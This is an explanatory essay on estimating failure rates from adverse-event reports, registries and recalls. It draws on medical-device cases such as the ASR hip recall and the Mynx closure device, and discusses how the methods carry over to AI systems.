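# Estimating failure rates of deployed AI systems from registries, incident reports and recalls

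## What has to be counted to estimate a failure rate

Post-market surveillance is the monitoring of a product after it goes on sale. Medical regulators depend on it because the studies done before approval are usually too small and too short to show rare failures. For devices such as pacemakers and hip implants, regulators use registries that follow each use of a device, reports of suspected failures, and recalls. AI systems now read medical images, drive taxis and answer questions for a large part of the world's population, and the people who regulate, build and use them want to know how often they fail. An obvious idea is to borrow the medical methods, but whether they work for AI depends on some short arithmetic that is the same for medical devices and AI systems.

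A failure rate is the number of failures of a defined kind divided by the exposure, which is the amount of use in which they could have occurred. Suppose a vending machine sometimes keeps a customer's coins and delivers nothing. If this happens 5 times in 1,000 coin purchases, the failure rate is 5 per 1,000. Card purchases are not part of the exposure, because a card payment cannot lose coins. The count also depends on the case definition, the written rule for what counts as a failure, such as whether to include a can that sticks and drops after a kick. A looser rule raises the rate without any change in the machine. The owner hears about lost coins only when a customer calls to report them. If one in five affected customers calls, the reporting fraction (the share of real failures that reach the owner's records) is 20%.

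### Registries, adverse event reports and recalls

The owner's notebook corresponds to a file of adverse event reports, which manufacturers, hospitals and patients send to a regulator about suspected failures or harms. In the United States these reports go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes them in a database called MAUDE. A typical report contains the device's model and lot number, the outcome for the patient and a free-text account of the event. FDA's *MDR Data Files* lists 82 fields in the main record and 48 in the device record. None of these fields records how many times the device was used, and the reports leave out the thousands of patients for whom the same device worked.

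Such a file comes from passive surveillance, which relies on someone noticing and reporting an event. Active surveillance looks for outcomes in every recorded use, or in a planned sample of uses. The National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) distinguishes the two by the regulator's role, which is to collect what others provide in a passive system and to seek information out in an active one. No reliable count of the devices in clinical use existed for most of the American programmes it reviewed.

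A registry supplies that figure by enrolling every use of a product, or as many as possible, and recording the outcomes, including uses that went well. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2016), through which regulators in different countries coordinate, includes coverage of the exposed population in its definition of a registry. The vending machine's equivalent is a sensor that logs each purchase and whether a can fell. Failures and exposure then come from the same source, so it is valid to divide failures by exposure. But a registry records only the outcomes listed on its form, and only while follow-up lasts. If the only failure listed is a repeat operation, a patient who puts up with a painful implant counts as a success.

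FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* defines a recall as a manufacturer's correction or removal of a device to address a problem that violates the law. A correction can take place wherever the device is, and for software it is often an update. FDA keeps a separate category, market withdrawal, for minor violations and routine adjustments. A recall therefore documents a decision about a product. Because one recall may follow hundreds of injuries or a flaw found before it hurt anyone, recall counts don't show how many failures occurred. Recall notices often state how many units they cover, though, and this is occasionally the only public clue to how many exist.

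### The reporting identity

One equation connects a pile of reports to the failure rate behind it:

**expected reports = failure rate × exposure × reporting fraction + reports not caused by the product**

The last term covers cases such as a customer pressing the wrong button or a patient's headache having another cause. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE)* warns that the database cannot be used to calculate the incidence of an event, for reasons that match the equation almost term by term. Under-reporting affects the reporting fraction, inaccurate reports and the lack of any check that the device caused the event affect the last term, and missing information about how often people use the device leaves the exposure unknown.

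Suppose a product has drawn 40 reports in 1 million uses and, generously, that all 40 are correct. If half of all failures lead to a report, there were 40 ÷ 0.5, or 80, failures per million uses. If only 1% do, there were 40 ÷ 0.01, or 4,000. We can't tell from the reports alone which rate is right, and waiting for more of them wouldn't help. Ten times as much use would produce about 400 reports in 10 million uses, and the two possible rates would still be 80 and 4,000 per million.

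In practice the exposure is often missing as well. Filan, Bowey and Joyce (2024), in *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility*, examined 1,016 MAUDE reports on a magnetic rod that surgeons implant in children with curved spines and lengthen from outside the body. The manufacturer had not published how many children had received one. The researchers started from a hospital centre's figure of 3,000 patients by May 2019, assumed another 3,000 since then, and estimated roughly one report for every six children. Most children have two rods, so some may account for two reports.

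In the same study, a share of reports could easily be mistaken for a failure rate. Of the 302 reports on rods made before 26 March 2015, 109 (36%) described a broken drive pin. (The paper gives 56.5%, which is 109 divided by the 193 reports without a broken pin.) The manufacturer had put the risk at 5%. These figures need not conflict, because the 5% refers to all rods and the 36% only to rods that had already gone wrong badly enough for someone to file a report. Even if a product almost never failed, 36% of its reports could still describe broken pins.

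### How much goes unreported

To measure a reporting fraction, researchers have to find failures independently of the reporting system, for instance by searching hospital records, and then check how many of them the system received. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) collected 37 such studies of medicines from 12 countries. The median study found that 94% of adverse reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. The median was lower, at 85%, for specific serious reactions to specific drugs. However, the studies differed widely in method and setting, and each treated the cases found by its own intensive search as the true total, though that search may have missed some.

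The spread in reporting rates matters more than the median. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review, cites two studies of skin reactions to drugs so severe that a doctor could hardly overlook them. In Canada, 4% of 674 episodes over six years were reported to the national programme, while staff at a single Australian centre had reported 71.6% of 81 cases. Applied to the 40 reports above, these fractions give estimates of 1,000 and 56 failures per million.

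The best-known figure for devices is older and more extreme. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986), a General Accounting Office audit for the US Senate, surveyed a nationally representative sample of community hospitals about their most significant problems with ten types of device during 1984. It found that 99% of the problems had never reached the FDA. Hospitals told manufacturers about only 51% of the problems, according to GAO's *Medical Devices* (1987), and slightly more than half of the professionals surveyed did not know that the FDA had a reporting system. Fewer than half of the problems that hurt a patient were reported outside the hospital.

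People still quote the 99% figure, but it describes the year before a December 1984 rule made reporting compulsory for manufacturers. It also covers problems of every size, only 9% of which involved an injury. GAO conceded that the FDA may not need to hear of every fault, but judged a loss of 99% too high for any effective system. The rule did not end underreporting. GAO (1989) found that only about a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report did so in any given year, and could not establish how many of the others had something to report.

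Recent work on devices tends to measure the share of people who report failures rather than the share of failures reported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health workers and found that about 45% had encountered an adverse event involving a device and about 17% had ever reported one. Dividing 17 by 45 gives 38%, but this is not the fraction of events reported, because both figures count people, and a nurse who saw thirty failures and reported one counts as someone who reports.

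None of these numbers can be applied directly to another product. They do show that reporting rates of a few percent are common, that mandatory reporting does not guarantee complete reporting, and that an estimate that assumes full reporting may be too low by a factor of ten or more.

### When a comparison survives underreporting

A comparison of failure rates can be sound even when the reporting fraction is unknown, as long as it is the same on both sides. Suppose product A draws 40 correct reports per million uses and product B draws 20. If 10% of failures lead to reports for both products, the true rates are 400 and 200 per million. If 1% do, the true rates are 4,000 and 2,000. A fails twice as often as B in either case, because the equal fraction cancels when one rate is divided by the other. The same holds for one product in two periods. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident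 Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) bases its method for AI on this property, because a stable bias cancels out of a trend if the way of measuring stays fixed.

If A's manufacturer runs a busy complaints line that catches 20% of failures, while B's catches 5%, the true rates become 200 for A and 400 for B, so the product with more reports is the safer one. Mistaken reports also distort the comparison. If 10 of the reports on each product are mistaken, 30 correct reports remain for A and 10 for B, a ratio of three to one rather than two to one. Such differences between products are normal. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a review of reports on heart catheters from competing manufacturers, does not rank the products by risk because they had been on the market for different lengths of time and used in unknown numbers of procedures, and their manufacturers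 had different reporting habits.

Report counts can't be compared over time when the reporting rules change. American hospitals, manufacturers and doctors sent the FDA about 2,500 device reports a year under voluntary reporting and about 18,000 a year in the first three years of the compulsory rule, according to GAO's *Medical Devices*, an audit of how the rule worked. This increase does not mean that devices became seven times more dangerous. After Congress extended reporting duties in 1990, GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) counted almost four times as many manufacturer reports in fiscal years 1991 to 1994 as in the four years before. Growth has continued since, from 304,407 device records for 2010 to 2,888,001 for 2025. FDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview* names better reporting as the likely reason for rising totals, and adds that widely used products draw more reports because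 more people use them.

Publicity can have the same effect within weeks, which drug-safety researchers call stimulated reporting. In 2017 New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) found that reports after the switch rose from 6 a month before any press coverage to 79 a month in the four months when the main television news ran stories about patients who blamed the new tablets. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the bulletins had mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24. The paper attributes the jump to a nocebo effect, in which people who expect a medicine to harm them feel worse or blame it for ordinary symptoms. In the identity, symptoms wrongly blamed on the tablets belong to the last term. The broadcasts may also have prompted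 patients with genuine reactions to come forward, which would raise the reporting fraction. Monthly counts cannot separate these two effects, but neither means that the drug became thirteen times as dangerous.

*Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) tested whether FDA warnings have the same effect. For 43 drugs, it compared reports before and after the real warning, then repeated the comparison around a sham date five quarters earlier, when nothing had happened. Reports rose after 21 of the real warnings and 25 of the sham ones, and rises of 50% or more followed 7 of each. A few drugs did show a clear jump. The result does not contradict the New Zealand one, since four of the five authors worked for a company whose business is analysing such data, and a regulator's notice gets much less attention than the evening news. But because reports were often rising anyway,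 stimulated reporting should be checked case by case, and a sham date is an easy way to do so.

### Rare events and zero counts

Chance also adds uncertainty. When failures occur independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is m, the probability of exactly k failures is e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!, and the standard deviation is √m. A 95% confidence interval is the range of values of m that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. It runs from about 1 to 10 for 4 reports, from about 29 to 54 for 40, and from about 360 to 440 for 400, so the relative uncertainty shrinks as the count grows.

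In the worked example, the interval is 57 to 109 failures per million if half of all failures lead to reports, and about 2,900 to 5,400 if 1% do. Chance makes the estimate here uncertain by a factor of about two, and the unknown reporting fraction makes it uncertain by a factor of fifty. Published confidence intervals usually account only for chance.

In February 2020 the manufacturer of the spinal rods recalled one model because an end cap could come off. The recall covered 3,502 rods, and Filan and colleagues found twelve reports of the fault from before the notice, or 0.34%. The manufacturer's figure was 0.5%. The Poisson interval for twelve events is about 6 to 21, or 0.18% to 0.60% of the rods, so chance alone could explain the difference. A few unreported failures could also explain it, and the interval does not account for those.

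A product with no known failures can still have a failure rate above zero. If the expected number of failures is m, the Poisson probability of seeing none is e^(−m), which falls to 5% when m is 2.996, or about 3. If m were above 3, at least one failure would therefore occur more than 95% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of uses gives the "rule of three", which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n uses without a failure. For a system that has run 1,000 times without a failure, that limit is about 3 failures per 1,000 uses.

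The upper limit of 3 ÷ n on the failure rate, after n uses without a reported failure, assumes that someone would have noticed every failure. With underreporting, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × reporting fraction). A million uses without a report therefore rule out rates above 3 per million if reporting is complete, but only rates above 300 per million if 1% of failures lead to a report. Estimates like this also assume that failures are independent, which may not hold for software because every copy of a program contains the same bug. Forty reports may describe 40 separate accidents or the effects of one faulty update, and in the second case the Poisson interval is much too narrow.

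### Four strengths of result

Data that cannot support a failure rate may still support a weaker but useful result. The table lists the kinds of result from weakest to strongest. A benchmark, in the third row, is the failure rate of whatever the system is compared with, such as human drivers or a rival device, in similar use.

| Result | What it establishes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signal | This failure can happen and deserves investigation | A case definition and a few credible reports |
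| Trend | Failures per use of this product are rising or falling | The change in exposure, and a steady reporting fraction |
| Comparison | This product fails more or less often than a benchmark | Exposure for both, in similar use, with the same case definition and equal reporting fractions |
| Absolute rate | This product fails so many times per million uses | Exposure, plus either a complete count of failures or a measured reporting fraction, with mistaken reports removed |

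A trend is usually easier to establish than a comparison because the same people tend to report on the same product from year to year, whereas two manufacturers seldom have identical reporting habits. The four kinds of result are ranked by how much they claim, but a warning can still be the most valuable. Twelve reports about loose end caps were too few, and their coverage too uncertain, to give a precise rate, but they were enough to show a defect that a surgeon would want to know about.

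### Why AI systems are harder to count

An AI product can change from one month to the next under the same name, whereas a hip implant stays the same for as long as it is in the body. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published test results to estimate how often ChatGPT's default model gave an undesired reply in difficult conversations about self-harm. The share was about 60% until July 2025, about 20% in August and September, and about 8% from October. An average for 2025 would not describe any version available at the end of that year. Failures and exposure therefore both have to be counted by version, but a version may no longer be in use by the time it has accumulated enough failures for a narrow interval.

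One model is also used in many products. A company may build a tutoring app, a customer-service agent and a tool for summarising medical notes on the same model, and complaints about each go to a different firm, so a fault in the shared model looks like several unrelated problems. Data on how much the model is used are just as scattered. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2024 edition of an index that grades AI developers on openness, in which the average score for disclosing how people use their models was 15%. The report suggests that companies that host models for download, or run them for customers, could publish periodic counts of downloads, queries or users.

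Errors that leave no visible trace are probably the hardest to count. A broken rod shows up on an X-ray, but a false sentence from a chatbot looks like a true one, and a scan with a tumour that an image-reading program missed looks healthy at the time. Only someone who already knows the answer will spot the mistake, so reporting is likely to be weakest where people depend on the system most. Bommasani and colleagues observe that even compulsory reporting systems suffer from underreporting, and that those who must report need the means to detect the event. Some harms are also too private for anyone to report. Mengesha and colleagues note this of conversations about suicide, and see surveys and platform data as the only way to learn about them.

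These problems have partial remedies. Statisticians can use the overlap between two independent lists of incidents to estimate how many incidents both lists missed, a technique known as capture-recapture. A developer can also sample its own conversations, classify them with software, and correct for the software's mistakes. Use is easier to count for AI than for hip implants, because a system that runs on its developer's servers can log every use automatically. Developers' private files may therefore already contain the kind of exposure data that device regulators have lacked for decades.

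## Hip implants and artery-closure devices: registries that measured failure

Joint replacement is one of the few fields where regulators have exposure data, because several countries record nearly every operation. Sweden started a national registry in 1979, Finland and Norway followed in the 1980s, and Australia began in 1999. The Australian registry was the first to identify high failure rates in the ASR, a metal hip implant that surgeons used almost 100,000 times before its manufacturer, DePuy, recalled it in 2010. An American heart registry later measured a much smaller excess of complications with the Mynx, a device that seals arteries. Detecting the two problems required different statistics because hip failures take years to appear, while arterial complications take hours.

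### What the Australian registry counts

For each joint replacement in Australia, hospital staff fill in a form about the patient, the operation and the implant, and they post the forms to the registry monthly. Patients are included unless they telephone to opt out. Zhou, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Data Resource Profile*, put the registry's coverage of hip, knee and shoulder replacements at 99%. That figure comes from comparing the registry's records with those of hospitals and health departments, so it does not rely on the registry's data alone. *Outcome of primary resurfacing hip replacement*, an analysis of 12,093 Australian resurfacing operations, the type for which DePuy first sold the ASR, describes the same cross-check. The registry now holds more than 2.28 million procedures, according to its website, AOANJRR.

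The implant details on the form matter as much as the coverage. A hospital bill may show that a patient received an artificial hip without showing who made it. Holtzman and Redberg (2025), in *From Registry to Reality*, note that American insurance claims and electronic health records still do not report device identifiers consistently, which makes it hard to tell a bad implant from the good ones.

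The registry counts a failure when a surgeon performs a revision, an operation that removes, replaces or adds any part of the implant. Stephen Graves, the registry's director at the time of the ASR affair, called this an "unambiguous end point". The hospital files a form for a revision just as it does for a first operation, even if nobody suspects the implant or complains about it, so the reporting fraction for revisions is close to 100%. Twice a year the registry also matches its patients with the national death index to identify those who have died and can no longer have a revision.

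### Cumulative revision rates

Hip implants wear out over years, and patients in a registry have had theirs for different lengths of time. Dividing the number of revisions by the number of implants would count a hip implanted last month as a success, just like one that has lasted a decade. For a new product, which most patients received recently, this would give a failure rate that is far too low.

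Survival analysis deals with this by counting, for each period after surgery, how many of the hips still under observation needed a revision. If the patient dies or the data end before a revision, the hip is "censored", which means it counts in every period up to that point and in none afterwards. Suppose, for example, that an implant has 1,000 recipients.

| Year after surgery | Hips under observation at the start | Revised during the year | Share revised |
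|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| 2 | 600 | 18 | 3% |
| 3 | 300 | 12 | 4% |

At the end of the first year 380 unrevised hips drop out of observation, and at the end of the second another 282 do. The chance of getting through all three years without a revision is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96, or 0.913, so the cumulative revision rate at three years is 8.7%. Simple division gives 50 revisions in 1,000 hips, or 5%. In general, if d is the number of revisions in a period and n the number of hips under observation at its start,

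**cumulative revision rate = 1 − (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₖ/nₖ)**

The usual version, the Kaplan–Meier method, starts a new period at every date on which a revision occurs instead of once a year.

The calculation assumes that the censored hips would have failed at the same rate as those still under observation. This is reasonable when a hip is censored only because the patient had surgery recently. The assumption would be wrong if patients with painful hips tended to go abroad for their revisions. Treating deaths as censoring estimates how many hips would fail if every patient lived on. That estimate is useful for judging the implant, but it is higher than the share of patients who will actually have a second operation, because some die before they need one. The gap is larger for older patients.

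### The ASR, from first warning to recall

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold the ASR in two versions. The resurfacing version, which preserves more of the patient's thigh bone, came out in 2003, and the ASR XL, a total hip replacement, followed in 2004. Both had a metal head that turned in a metal cup. The metal cup was supposed to outlast the plastic cups in ordinary implants, but wear released cobalt and chromium debris that in some patients destroyed the tissue around the joint. Cohen (2011) reports in *Out of joint*, a *BMJ* investigation, that European rules at the time did not require a test in patients before sale. In the United States, the ASR XL needed only to be similar to an implant already on the market.

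In 2007 the Australian registry reported that 5.16% of DePuy's ASR hip implants had needed a revision within two years (95% confidence interval 3.50% to 7.56%). Surgeons expect about 1% a year, or 2% over two years, so even the bottom of the interval was well above normal. According to a talk by Graves that Cohen cites, the registry warned DePuy and the Australian regulator 17 times between 2007 and 2009. DePuy withdrew the ASR from Australia at the end of 2009, after Australian surgeons had cut back on using it.

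The rest of the world took longer than Australia. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* (Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce, 2014) describes what happened in Britain. In 2009 the National Joint Registry of England and Wales published a three-year revision rate of 7.5% for the resurfacing version, against a British benchmark of about 3%. It reported the implant to the regulator in April 2010. Members of the registry's steering committee later wrote that the registry had not been confident there was a problem until it analysed the data for 2008. DePuy announced a worldwide recall in late August 2010, three years after the first Australian figures, citing new, unpublished British data.

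de Steiger, Hang and colleagues (2011) then published the Australian registry's five-year results, based on 4,406 ASR XL operations and 1,167 resurfacings up to the end of 2009. The British figures below come from Healio's *DePuy recalls ASR Hip System due to revision rates* (2010), a news report on the company's announcement.

| Cumulative revision rate at five years | ASR, Australia (95% interval) | Comparison implants, Australia (95% interval) | ASR, England and Wales |
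|---|---|---|---|
| ASR XL total hip | 9.3% (7.3% to 11.9%) | 3.4% (3.3% to 3.5%) | about 13% |
| ASR resurfacing | 10.9% (8.7% to 13.6%) | 4.0% (3.7% to 4.5%) | about 12% |

In Australia, both versions failed about 2.7 times as often as their comparison group. The British and Australian figures agree fairly well for the resurfacing version, since 12% lies inside the Australian interval, but the British figure for the ASR XL is above the Australian interval. Differences in patients, surgeons or timing might explain this. The Australian data stop in December 2009. In April 2010 the British regulator issued an alert about all metal-on-metal hips, and Cohen reports a rapid rise in British revisions shortly afterwards. Surgeons and patients decide whether to revise a hip, and worried patients get more X-rays and blood tests. The alert may therefore have caused some of the rise, as in stimulated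 reporting, though these hips were also getting older and wearing out. *Framing the failure of medical implants* (Maniatopoulos, Hopkins and colleagues, 2019) gives a ten-year revision rate of 44% for the ASR. Extra checks may have raised that figure too, because DePuy had by then advised every patient to have the implant checked each year.

Averages also hid differences between patients. The British data showed the highest risk in women and in patients with femoral heads smaller than 50 mm across, so a surgeon who treated mostly large men could honestly have reported good results.

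DePuy disputed the Australian figures for years, with objections that any manufacturer could raise against a registry. It blamed surgeons for positioning the cup badly and said the registry had ignored the learning curve for a new technique. It pointed out that the surgeons who had designed the ASR had about half the Australian revision rate at two years. This explanation mattered because failures caused by inexperience would become less common as surgeons improved. The registry had the data to check it, and Graves told Cohen that surgeons who did many of the operations had the same failure rate as those who did few. DePuy's marketing team also disputed the registry's definition of a revision. But the registry applied that definition to every brand, so a broad definition would have raised all the rates, and there is no obvious reason why it would have raised the ASR's most.

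At the time of the recall, the company still maintained that earlier data showed the ASR performing in line with other large one-piece metal hips. That defence depends on comparing the ASR only with similar hips, and the Australian results do not fit it even then. De Steiger and colleagues found that the ASR XL had a significantly higher revision rate than both other metal-on-metal total hips and conventional implants in general.

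### The rule for flagging an outlier

The Australian registry screens implants for high revision rates even when no one has raised a suspicion. Zhou and colleagues describe three stages. First, a computer searches for implants whose revision rate is more than twice the median for their class, using a Poisson test at the 5% level and further thresholds to screen out flukes. Statisticians and surgeons at the registry then adjust for differences between patients and calculate a hazard ratio, which compares two implants' failure rates at the same time after surgery. If the difference persists, an independent panel of orthopaedic surgeons decides whether to name the implant in the annual report.

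Suppose that implants of some class normally need one revision per 100 implant-years, where an implant-year is one implant followed for one year. A new model has had 12 revisions in 500 implant-years, but the class rate predicts 5. Its rate is 2.4 times normal, and the Poisson distribution gives only about a 0.5% chance of 12 or more revisions at the class rate, so the computer would flag it. Another model has had 3 revisions in 100 implant-years, which is three times the normal rate. The class rate predicts 1, and chance would produce 3 or more about 8% of the time, so the computer would not flag this model without more data.

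Doubling is a demanding threshold, more so when the rest of the class performs poorly, and a product may look ordinary only because its competitors are poor. *What is the most appropriate comparator group to use* (2023) examined this with 413,417 Australian hip replacements. The registry's usual comparison group, which leaves out only large metal-on-metal hips, had a revision rate of 4.93% at ten years. Removing outdated materials, special-purpose designs and implants that the registry had already flagged lowered the rate to 4.30%, and 13 more components stood out against this stricter benchmark.

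### Mynx: comparing devices used on different patients

Doctors often open a blocked heart artery by threading a thin tube up from the groin, a procedure called percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI). They then close the hole in the groin artery by pressing on it by hand, which is slow and uncomfortable, or by using a closure device such as the Mynx. Regulators had approved these devices mostly on the basis of small studies.

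By 2011 some doctors and regulators suspected that the Mynx caused more complications than its rivals. Resnic, Majithia and colleagues (2017), in *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety*, tested this in the CathPCI Registry, which covers about 90% of PCI procedures in the United States. They counted any vascular complication, meaning bleeding or a large bruise where the tube went in, bleeding deep in the abdomen, or other damage to the artery that needed an intervention. Between January 2011 and September 2013, 73,124 patients received a Mynx after PCI through the groin. Of these patients, 1.2% had complications, compared with 0.8% of similar patients who received other closure devices. The relative risk, calculated before rounding, was 1.59 (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 1.78). Bleeding at the access site and blood transfusions were also more common with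 the Mynx, with relative risks of 1.34 and 1.23.

A hospital that used the Mynx on 250 patients a year would have seen about three complications instead of two. No doctor could notice that difference, and because every closure device occasionally leads to bleeding, few would think one more case worth reporting. Across the country, it added up to roughly 300 more complications over the study.

The comparison depends on the patients being similar. If doctors tended to choose the Mynx for frail patients, the device would look worse than it was. Resnic and colleagues used propensity matching to address this. Majithia, Matheny and colleagues, largely the same team, describe the steps in a follow-up, *Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification*.

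A statistical model first estimates each patient's propensity score, the probability that a patient with those characteristics would receive a Mynx and not another device. The model is a logistic regression on 15 variables, including age, sex, diabetes, kidney function and whether the procedure was an emergency:

**log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₅x₁₅**

Here p is the propensity score, the x's are the patient's characteristics, and the b's are weights fitted to the choices doctors made. Software then pairs each Mynx patient with a patient who had another device within six months of the same date and whose score differs by no more than 0.01. A Mynx patient with a score of 0.31 could have a partner with any score from 0.30 to 0.32. Partners may still differ, with one older and the other diabetic, but over thousands of pairs the characteristics in the model balance out between the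 groups.

In the follow-up study, the team matched every Mynx patient with a comparison patient, then checked whether the two groups were similar. No characteristic differed between them by more than a tenth of a standard deviation, a common limit for acceptable balance.

Matching can balance only the variables that the registry records. Majithia and colleagues mention that the form did not record exactly where the needle entered the artery, which affects bleeding. The 15 variables also include nothing about the hospital or the doctor. If less skilled doctors had preferred the Mynx, their mistakes would count against the device, and the confidence interval does not account for that.

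### Looking at the data every quarter

To detect problems early, the team's software, DELTA (Data Extraction and Longitudinal Trend Analysis), received new data every three months, rematched the patients and recalculated the difference in complication rates. It issued an alert if the confidence interval for that difference excluded zero. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2017), where DELTA's co-developer Michael Matheny worked, reported that the first alert came after nine months.

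Frequent checks increase the chance of a false alarm. When two devices are equally safe, a single test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in twenty. Ten tests on separate sets of data would raise at least one false alarm 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Repeated tests on a growing set of data reuse the earlier data, so the figure for ten equally spaced tests is lower, about 19%, but still almost four times the intended rate.

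DELTA used an adapted form of the O'Brien–Fleming method, which sets a very high bar for early looks and lowers it as data accumulate. In the classic version with K planned looks, the difference at look k must exceed

**C × √(K ÷ k) standard errors**

where C is a constant that keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. For ten looks C is about 2.09. The first look therefore requires a difference of 6.6 standard errors, the third 3.8 and the last 2.09, compared with 1.96 for a single test. Only a dramatic difference can set off an alert in the first few months, but the test at the end is almost as sensitive as if nobody had looked before.

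Two checks support the Mynx result. The alerts recurred in an independent sample of 48,992 patients treated between April 2014 and September 2015, which chance in the first sample would not explain. The same method was also applied to five clot-removing catheters that the researchers expected to perform alike, and over 33 months it raised no alert about deaths or major heart complications for any of them.

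When Majithia and colleagues reran the surveillance with Mynx patients from July 2009 onwards, 109,857 in all, the alert came in the third quarter of 2010, a year earlier than in the first study. The complication rates were 1.20% with Mynx and 0.73% with other devices. In that extra year, 24,949 more patients in the registry received a Mynx after PCI, which at these rates means about 117 more complications than with other devices. The paper estimates that 952 to 1,035 complications would have been avoided if the manufacturer had recalled the device at the first alert. This looks like an overestimate, because all 109,857 patients together had only about 516 more complications than they would have had with other devices. The paper's figure is close to the total number of complications one would expect in patients treated after the alert, including those that would have happened with any device.

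### Pooling several registries

A new device may take years to accumulate enough uses in any one hospital group or country to estimate its failure rate. Combining sources shortens the wait, provided that they count the same thing. A registry that counts replacing a worn liner as a revision will report a higher revision rate for the same hip than one that does not. The international society to which the Australian registry belongs therefore works on common terminology and methods. A National Academies publication lists standard definitions, a population denominator and follow-up for adverse events among the features of an ideal source of device data.

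In a distributed analysis, each hospital keeps its patient records, runs the same program on them and sends out only summaries, such as the number of uses, the number of failures and an estimated relative risk with its standard error. Keeping the records at the hospital removes many legal and commercial objections to taking part.

The next step is to combine the summaries, but adding up all the counts can give a misleading answer. Suppose five hospitals each use device A on 1,000 patients and device B on another 1,000. Device B leads to 10 complications in each hospital. Device A leads to 10 in four of them and 60 in the fifth. The totals are 100 for A and 50 for B, which gives a relative risk of 2.0 with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 2.8. This would suggest that device A doubles the risk, even though the two devices had the same number of complications in four of the five hospitals.

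A random-effects model allows for the possibility that the true effect differs from place to place. If yᵢ is the logarithm of the relative risk at hospital i, the model is

**yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ**

where μ is the average effect, uᵢ is the hospital's real departure from it, and eᵢ is chance. The variance of the departures, τ², measures how much the hospitals truly differ. Each hospital gets a weight of 1 ÷ (sᵢ² + τ²), where sᵢ is the standard error of its own estimate. When the hospitals agree, τ² is near zero and the precise estimates from large hospitals dominate. When they disagree, τ² is large, the weights become more equal, and the interval around the average widens. In the invented example, a common version of the model (DerSimonian–Laird) gives a relative risk of 1.5 with an interval from 0.65 to 3.3. The data no longer support a general statement that device A is worse. With only five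 hospitals even this interval is probably too narrow, because five results are too few for a good estimate of τ².

In *The data extraction and longitudinal trend analysis network study*, Kumar, Matheny and colleagues (2015) ran DELTA across five Massachusetts sites on 23,805 consecutive PCI procedures from 2008 to 2012. Two of the 24 safety analyses raised an alert, both about a closure device called Perclose. Patients who received it had 2.06 times the risk of any vascular complication and 4.14 times the risk of a minor one. But high complication rates at one centre largely drove the result, and further analyses using other risk-adjustment methods traced the problem to that centre's use of the device.

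The pooled figure of 2.06 would have been a poor guide for a doctor at one of the other four sites. It was still a useful alert, since something at that centre deserved attention, whether technique, training, the choice of patients or a habit of recording minor bruises. The alerts could also have arisen by chance. If each of 24 analyses has a 5% probability of a false alarm, we should expect about one false alarm, and the two Perclose alerts were not independent, because "any complication" includes minor ones.

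DePuy had defended the ASR by blaming the surgeons. That explanation was wrong for the ASR, but a similar one appears to have been largely right for Perclose. Researchers could tell in both cases only because their data identified who had used the device as well as the device itself.

### What these registries missed

A count of revisions misses patients who live with a painful hip because they are too frail for another operation, are waiting for one, or have a surgeon who sees nothing wrong on the X-ray. In March 2011 the British Orthopaedic Association wrote to its members about large metal-on-metal hips. The letter, quoted by Cohen, included a revision rate of 21% at four years, which could rise to 35% if every implant then known to be painful eventually needed revision. By that reckoning, the count of revisions had missed two in five failures.

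Since a pilot in 2018, the Australian registry has sent patients questionnaires about how they feel, before surgery and six months afterwards. Between 50% and 70% of patients completed them in the pilot, so these records are much less complete than the registry's records of operations, which cover 99% of them. Patients who answer may also differ from those who don't. Six months is too early to detect a fault like the ASR's, which tended to emerge after about two years.

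The CathPCI Registry has a similar gap because it stops following patients when they leave hospital. The 1.2% rate therefore counts only complications in hospital and omits bleeding that begins at home, for both the Mynx and its rivals. The comparison between devices still holds if late complications are about as common with each, but the absolute rate is too low.

The Mynx study also began with a device already under suspicion, so it showed that a registry can confirm or dismiss a suspicion within a year, but not that it can discover a fault nobody had thought of. The CathPCI data had been available for such comparisons before. Cardiac Interventions Today's *Postmarket surveillance of vascular closure devices* describes an earlier study of 1,861,566 patients from 1,089 sites that compared eight ways of closing the artery, including the original Mynx. Monitoring every device for every complication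 would involve many more comparisons and raise more false alarms, which people would have to investigate. Majithia and colleagues add that nobody has settled what should follow an alert. Because even trivial differences become statistically significant in very large samples, they want regulators to decide beforehand how large a risk would call for action.

More than 50 clinicians, researchers and administrators run the Australian registry, still largely on paper forms. The government funded it through grants until 2009, when a new law let the government recover part of the cost through a levy on the orthopaedic industry. Once a registry exists, further studies cost less. A trial of blood-thinning drugs that recruited more than 15,000 patients through the Australian registry cost less than A$1 million, while most large surgical trials cost more than A$5 million.

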